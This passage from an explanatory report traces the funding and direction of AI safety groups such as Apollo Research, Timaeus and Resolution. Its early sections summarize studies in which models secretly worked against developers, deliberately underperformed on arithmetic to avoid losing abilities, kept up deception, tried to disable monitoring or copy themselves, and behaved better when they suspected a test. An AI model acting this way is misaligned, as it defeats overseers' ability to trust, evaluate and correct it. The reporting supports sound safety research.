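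Apollo's main study, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, 2024), followed in December 2024. Three of its six researchers, Hobbhahn, Scheurer and Shah, had received LTFF grants. The study tested six leading models in six kinds of scenario. In a typical scenario, the model received a goal and a set of files, which revealed that its developers wanted something else or planned to monitor or replace it. The researchers recorded whether the model secretly worked against its developers.

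Five of the six models, all except GPT-4o, schemed in at least one scenario. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of multiplication questions correctly when it had a reason to do well. When it read that a high score would lead developers to remove some of its abilities, it got 34% right. OpenAI's o1 kept up its deception on more than 85% of follow-up questions.

Other rates were low. According to OpenAI's system card for o1, the model tried to switch off its monitoring in 5% of the relevant tests and to copy itself elsewhere in 2%. Many scenarios also included an instruction to pursue the goal at all costs. The study therefore showed that these models could scheme, but not how often they would do so in normal use.

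In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI tested a possible remedy. They trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, in which a model deliberately hides or distorts relevant information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

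Some of that fall may be misleading, because a model that behaves well when it recognizes a test might behave worse in real use. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. When the researchers edited the reasoning to make a model more aware of this, it took fewer covert actions, and when they made it less aware, it took more. Even a 0.4% rate would also add up to many failures in a widely used model, which acts millions of times.

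Apollo's experiments had a practical advantage over Timaeus's. They measured behaviour that companies and governments already worried about, in the models those companies were about to sell. Apollo also had a reason to repeat the tests on each new model. But the results do little to explain why a model schemes, which is the kind of question Timaeus is trying to answer with its methods.

### Does a group need a hook to grow?

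A founder can raise a large sum without an early experiment that has a measurable result. Open Philanthropy gave Apollo its startup grant months before the summit demonstration. SFF and Lightspeed gave Orthogonal more than they gave Timaeus in 2023, although Orthogonal's agenda was purely theoretical.

Judging by the dates, the LLC could have helped Timaeus get funding. Lau and colleagues published the LLC estimator in August 2023, at about the time the regrantors' money arrived and before SFF's grant. Open Philanthropy made its two grants in January 2025, after the papers on stages and attention heads had come out.

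At least one donor, Adam Gleave, supported the 2024 proposal more because of the team than because of the LLC. He had doubts about the theory but praised the team for working well together and producing a lot. If the approach failed, he expected them to notice and move on to something useful.

The experiments may have mattered more as a way to divide up the work. In the study of developmental stages, Hoogland ran the experiments on the smaller model and George Wang, one of Timaeus's first research assistants, ran those on the language model. Murfet had proposed the method, and Liam Carroll helped with the code. In the compression study, Einar Urdshals ran the experiments while Edmund Lau developed the theory. A new colleague could apply an existing tool to another model and have a result within months.

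Orthogonal had no experiments to divide among collaborators, which may be why it stayed small despite its funding. But Timaeus also had Murfet, whose Melbourne group supplied the agenda, some of the collaborators, and most of what drew people in, so nobody can tell from this case how much the results mattered by themselves.

An early measurable result is clearly not enough to lead a researcher to found an organization. Joseph Bloom had a checkable result before his first grant, and his SAE Lens library later gave other researchers a tool they could use immediately. That start was at least as good as Timaeus's and could have supported a research group, but Bloom took a job at the UK's AI Security Institute instead.

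## Did the founders still set the research direction after their groups grew?

When Timaeus merged into Resolution in 2026, its founders gave up the final say over their research. Marius Hobbhahn still leads Apollo Research, but it no longer has the interpretability team that his co-founder Lee Sharkey led. The founders agreed to both changes, mainly because they thought the research would get further that way.

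### Why Timaeus merged

Resolution launched in June 2026 as Sequent. It announced its new name two weeks later because a friend of the team had launched a company called Sequent about a month before them. The founders came from Timaeus and the Alignment Team of the UK AI Security Institute, which had run a £30 million grant programme called the Alignment Project.

The new organization, Resolution, wants strong reasons to believe that a superintelligent AI would be safe before anyone trains one. In its launch announcement, it argues that AI companies are unlikely to find such reasons by testing models and fixing the problems that appear. A model that behaves well in tests may behave differently during long tasks that nobody can fully control. Resolution plans to pursue several lines of theory and experiment at once, and accepts that all of them could fail.

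The founders thought that changing how companies train their most advanced models required one large organization. Several small non-profits worked on alignment theory, but neither they nor Timaeus had changed how companies did this training, and there might be only two or three years left to do so.

They also wanted AI systems to do much of the research. By mid-2026, AI could write and run experiments, and it had disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check a proof. Experiments are still necessary because a correct proof about a simplified model may not apply to a real one. This kind of research needs skilled engineers and a lot of computing, and small non-profits struggle to pay for either.

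Security was another reason. AI companies sometimes keep their newest models private for long periods and may refuse to share them with outsiders who cannot protect them. A large organization can spread the cost of good security over many projects.

The two founding groups also thought their research fitted together. One of Resolution's main subjects is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, usually with help from other AI systems. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue and a judge picks the winner. Even if theorists could prove that debate is safe when both debaters play perfectly, ordinary training might never produce debaters that do. Singular learning theory (SLT) might help predict what training will produce. It might also show Timaeus's researchers when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for, which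 scalable oversight could help them decide.

The institute had already worked with Timaeus and paid for its study of model compression. But the founders thought separate organizations shared ideas too slowly. If two groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will have only a handful of chances to learn from each other. It is too early to tell whether combining the groups has helped.

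### Who decides what Resolution studies?

A few research directors, who all report to Irving, have substantial freedom to choose their area's projects, hire its staff and shape its culture. The founders wanted to keep what they thought made small alignment teams succeed, including focus, strong opinions and little time spent on coordination.

Resolution aims to have 40–80 full-time staff within two years of its launch. In June, Irving listed six initial research areas: learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, agent foundations, philosophy, and "personas" (the clusters of related traits that models pick up from human writing). If Resolution divided its staff evenly, each area would have about 7–13 people, including support staff, which is roughly the size of Timaeus before the merger.

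SLT used to be the core of Timaeus's work and is now part of one research area. The founders had always meant to branch out, and van Wingerden and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they expected to work on a broader agenda over time. Daniel Murfet, who directed research at Timaeus, is the obvious person to direct learning theory. If he does, he would still choose most of its projects, but Irving would presumably decide if they disagreed about how much of Resolution's money the area should get.

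Resolution's research areas may change. It says the final list depends on which directors join, and it has invited researchers to propose subjects it has missed. Luck also affected who is in charge. Irving left the institute for family reasons, and if he had stayed, Timaeus might have merged on different terms or not at all.

### What does relying on one funder mean?

The founders could have joined an AI company and gained access to its models and its security. They stayed outside partly so that they could speak out more loudly if they found that alignment was harder than the companies assumed ("we might need to yell"). They also thought safety research inside the companies had narrowed to too few ideas, most of them purely experimental. In *Import AI 461*, Jack Clark welcomed the new group's ability to raise the alarm, even though he co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies it might criticize.

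Resolution is much less independent of its funder. It says all its initial funding will come from Coefficient Giving. The $160 million grant consists of a $108 million base and another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. It took six weeks to go from the first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient Giving describes the grant as its largest ever for AI safety.

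Resolution had aimed to raise $100–150 million, so the base alone reached the lower end of its target. That base is about 43 times what Timaeus had for all of 2025.

None of the published conditions concerns research topics, but they reward growth. A director who preferred a small team could make it harder for Resolution to get the other $52 million. Coefficient Giving also encourages its strongest grantees to think about how they could spend more. It is therefore more likely to influence how fast Resolution grows than which theories it studies.

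A lack of money had also limited the founders' choices, and was one reason Timaeus did not complete the studies it proposed in 2024. The same researchers may have more freedom from month to month with one generous funder than they did with several smaller ones.

A group that depends on one funder is at risk when its grant runs out. Coefficient Giving supplied perhaps 60% of Timaeus's money for 2025, so Timaeus might have survived with a smaller team if it had lost that support. Resolution would lose all its funding, and few funders could replace it, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire main round in 2026 came to $63 million. Leaders who know this may avoid research or public statements that their funder would dislike, even if the funder never asks them to.

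Resolution plans to seek a mix of funders once it has results. It thinks a lot of new money could come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who profit when Anthropic goes public. Those donors would make Resolution less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but their wealth would come from two of the companies it may need to criticize.

### Joining a large organization instead of founding one

Later in 2026, Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, all theorists, joined Resolution as its agent foundations team. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen describes their work as a continuation of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Gillen wants AI researchers to be able to reason precisely about situations they have not yet seen, as most engineers can, for a superintelligent system that keeps learning, modifies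 itself and deals with other agents. The team's first projects are on concepts, trust between agents, and the foundations of game theory.

Gillen once lived on an LTFF stipend for alignment research. Few employers wanted the kind of theory Gillen works on, so people in the field mostly had to rely on personal grants or start their own groups. Vanessa Kosoy started a group but could not raise enough money on Manifund to hire a third member. Gillen's team, which began with five people, wants to build on the same tradition as Kosoy's infra-Bayesian theory. Its members can use Resolution's funding, engineers and computing without raising money for their own organization. Resolution says it pays well above the norm for non-profits and universities.

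In exchange, they have to accept being associated with research they might not choose to do. Gillen worried that Resolution's attempts to automate alignment research could also make AI more capable in general, which might leave less time to make it safe. Gillen's best guess is that Resolution will use models' existing abilities and avoid research that improves them. Even so, the team does not want its arrival to count as "a moral or technical endorsement" of everything else at Resolution.

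Gillen expects most AI safety research, including the team's, to be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon, and generally considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority. Irving also wants AI development to slow down now, but is betting that faster, automated research can help in time. Gillen's team is willing to try automation but isn't sure how much it will help.

The team published these doubts in the post announcing its arrival, and Resolution plans to publish some of its future discussions about them, which suggests that it tolerates disagreement. But a founder who thinks a project is dangerous can refuse to start it, while the head of one team in a larger organization can only object or leave.

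### Fewer places for beginners?

Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, which might make it harder for others to start as Hoogland did. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the institute's Alignment Team had bet on building up the field, and that Resolution was "pivoting more to the machines".

Resolution acknowledges that this could reduce opportunities for people early in their careers, which it says would be unwelcome. If AI takes over more of the routine research, new ideas will be worth more, and the founders think healthy sciences get many of those ideas from contact between generations.

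Its planned remedies are mostly indirect. It has asked for suggestions, such as postdoc-style positions for younger researchers with their own agendas. It is talking to organizations that train people, and it intends to encourage funders to support smaller groups. By default, it will publish its research quickly and openly after checking for dangerous uses. It also hopes to share its tools for automated research, but the security required for access to private models may make this difficult.

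Two of the plans could help beginners more directly. The Coefficient Giving grant includes money for Resolution to fund outside alignment research and field-wide services. Gillen's team plans to hire interns and junior researchers after recruiting more experienced people. But Resolution describes its grants budget as small and gives no figure, and Gillen gives no date for the junior jobs. For now, a newcomer would still need a stipend or a programme such as MATS first.

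### Apollo loses its interpretability team

At the end of 2024, interpretability was still a large part of Apollo Research's plans. One project tried to detect deception from a model's internal activity. Early results suggested the methods could serve as one safeguard among several but were too unreliable to use alone. A large donor had also commissioned Apollo to design a programme to support the whole field. In its 18-month update, Apollo said it wanted to become an interpretability centre outside the AI companies, with ideas that differed from theirs, and was looking for a large funder for this.

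Within six months, Sharkey had left Apollo. Filan (2025) introduces him in *41*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, as a researcher at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, Sharkey said Apollo had decided to concentrate on evaluations, which left his team "a bit in the lurch", though they had all agreed it was the right step. Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq went with him. Sharkey already knew Goodfire well because he had introduced two of its founders to each other.

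Sharkey gave Apollo's focus as the reason for the split, but money may also have contributed. The interviewer pointed out that Goodfire had raised $50 million from investors while Apollo relied on philanthropy, and Sharkey agreed that this could make a big difference to how far the research could grow. Apollo had been looking for a major interpretability funder only months earlier.

The team took its main idea to Goodfire. Instead of splitting up a network's activity, as sparse autoencoders do, Sharkey and his colleagues wanted to split up its parameters, which contain the procedure that the network has learned. Their method searches for a set of components that meets three requirements:

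- the components add up to the original network;
- the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input;
- each component is as simple as possible.

A network that recognizes both cats and the Eiffel Tower might use largely different components for each, which researchers could then study separately. The first version of the method took a lot of compute and was very sensitive to its settings. The team published a more stable version at Goodfire, and it recovered the expected components in small models whose workings were already known.

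Like Gillen's team, these researchers kept their agenda by taking it to a larger organization. Apollo lost that work, although Hobbhahn had launched the group expecting behavioural tests alone to eventually fail. That problem has since become more urgent. In its May 2026 update, Apollo reported that advanced models can learn during training to reason about who is overseeing them, and appear better behaved when they do. Apollo can study that reasoning while models write it out legibly, but it expects this to become less reliable. It may have to depend on other groups, such as Goodfire, for methods that examine models' internals.

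Hobbhahn's side of the agenda also changed. Apollo now puts more emphasis on what it calls the "Science of Scheming" than on testing current models, because testing cannot show what the next generation of models will do. The new research covers whether future models will develop unwanted goals by default and whether training against those goals will fail. One current study examines whether misalignment gets worse as developers train models on longer tasks.

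Of the eight people named at Apollo Research's launch, only Hobbhahn, Chris Akin and Jérémy Scheurer are among the about 36 employees it lists in 2026. The staff list has categories for science, governance, and monitoring and product, but none for interpretability.

### Why Apollo became a company

In December 2024, Apollo had just obtained US non-profit status for its own foundation and planned to leave its fiscal sponsor within a few months. Instead, it stayed for another year, then became a public benefit corporation in January 2026 to keep up with growing demand for its work.

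Hobbhahn gave further reasons in *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal essay that accompanied the announcement. He expected it would soon be possible to spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety research, and guessed that investors would usually provide the money faster than philanthropists. He also thought the most influential organizations in almost every field had been companies and governments, and rarely non-profits. If AI safety became a large market, he wanted some of its leading companies to care about extreme risks.

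He made an exception for theoretical work such as agent foundations and for most AI governance work, which he thought should remain non-profit because the market would pull it towards something easier to sell. By that standard, Resolution chose the right legal form for its research.

#### The safeguards

Apollo Research reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI development. If the board grows to six seats, a second mission director will join it. Mission directors would hold a third of the seats at either size, so they could question decisions but not outvote the other directors. Apollo was still working on further safeguards when it announced this arrangement.

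Apollo's company also had to deal fairly with the non-profit that donors had funded. It hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted, then paid the non-profit that price. The non-profit will spend its remaining money in line with its original purpose, for example on research into scheming. Investors offered more than Apollo wanted to raise, which presumably let it choose those who supported its mission.

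#### Could the product change the research?

Apollo's product, Watcher, monitors coding agents and can block harmful actions. Customers will want it to catch everyday problems, such as an agent leaking a password, but Apollo also wants it to catch scheming.

Hobbhahn called the main danger "getting pulled sideways". An organization might start by selling safety tests to AI companies, find that those companies pay more for tests of general ability or for environments in which to train models, and gradually switch. It might also find that AI companies are too small a market and start serving other businesses, where it would learn little about extreme risks. He also worried about his own judgement, because nearly every compromise comes with an argument that more revenue now will pay for more safety later.

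A commenter on the essay thought a company should first build whatever sells, then return to safety a year later with more money and staff. But a company that has succeeded at something else may have little reason to return. *AI safety needs startups* discusses the worry that safety companies abandon their original purpose. It gives Anthropic as the strongest example but finds too few cases to establish a pattern. Leap Laboratories, which moved to crops and materials, could be another case.

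The product could also improve the research. Apollo's monitoring team has a research group and a product group, and the researchers can learn from failures in real use that a non-profit would rarely see. In a 2026 hiring notice, Apollo Research advertised several product engineering jobs, but it also promised more research on monitoring and more attempts to break AI companies' own safeguards, following a successful test of one at Anthropic.

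So far, Apollo's research on scheming has not obviously moved towards what sells best. Four months after the company raised its first investment, it prioritized research on future models over tests of current ones, which AI companies already paid for. But the product is new, and the pressure to put it first will probably grow if investors expect returns or sales fall short. Hobbhahn thought monitoring was the most promising way to serve both customers and the mission, but acknowledged in January that nobody had yet confirmed this in practice.
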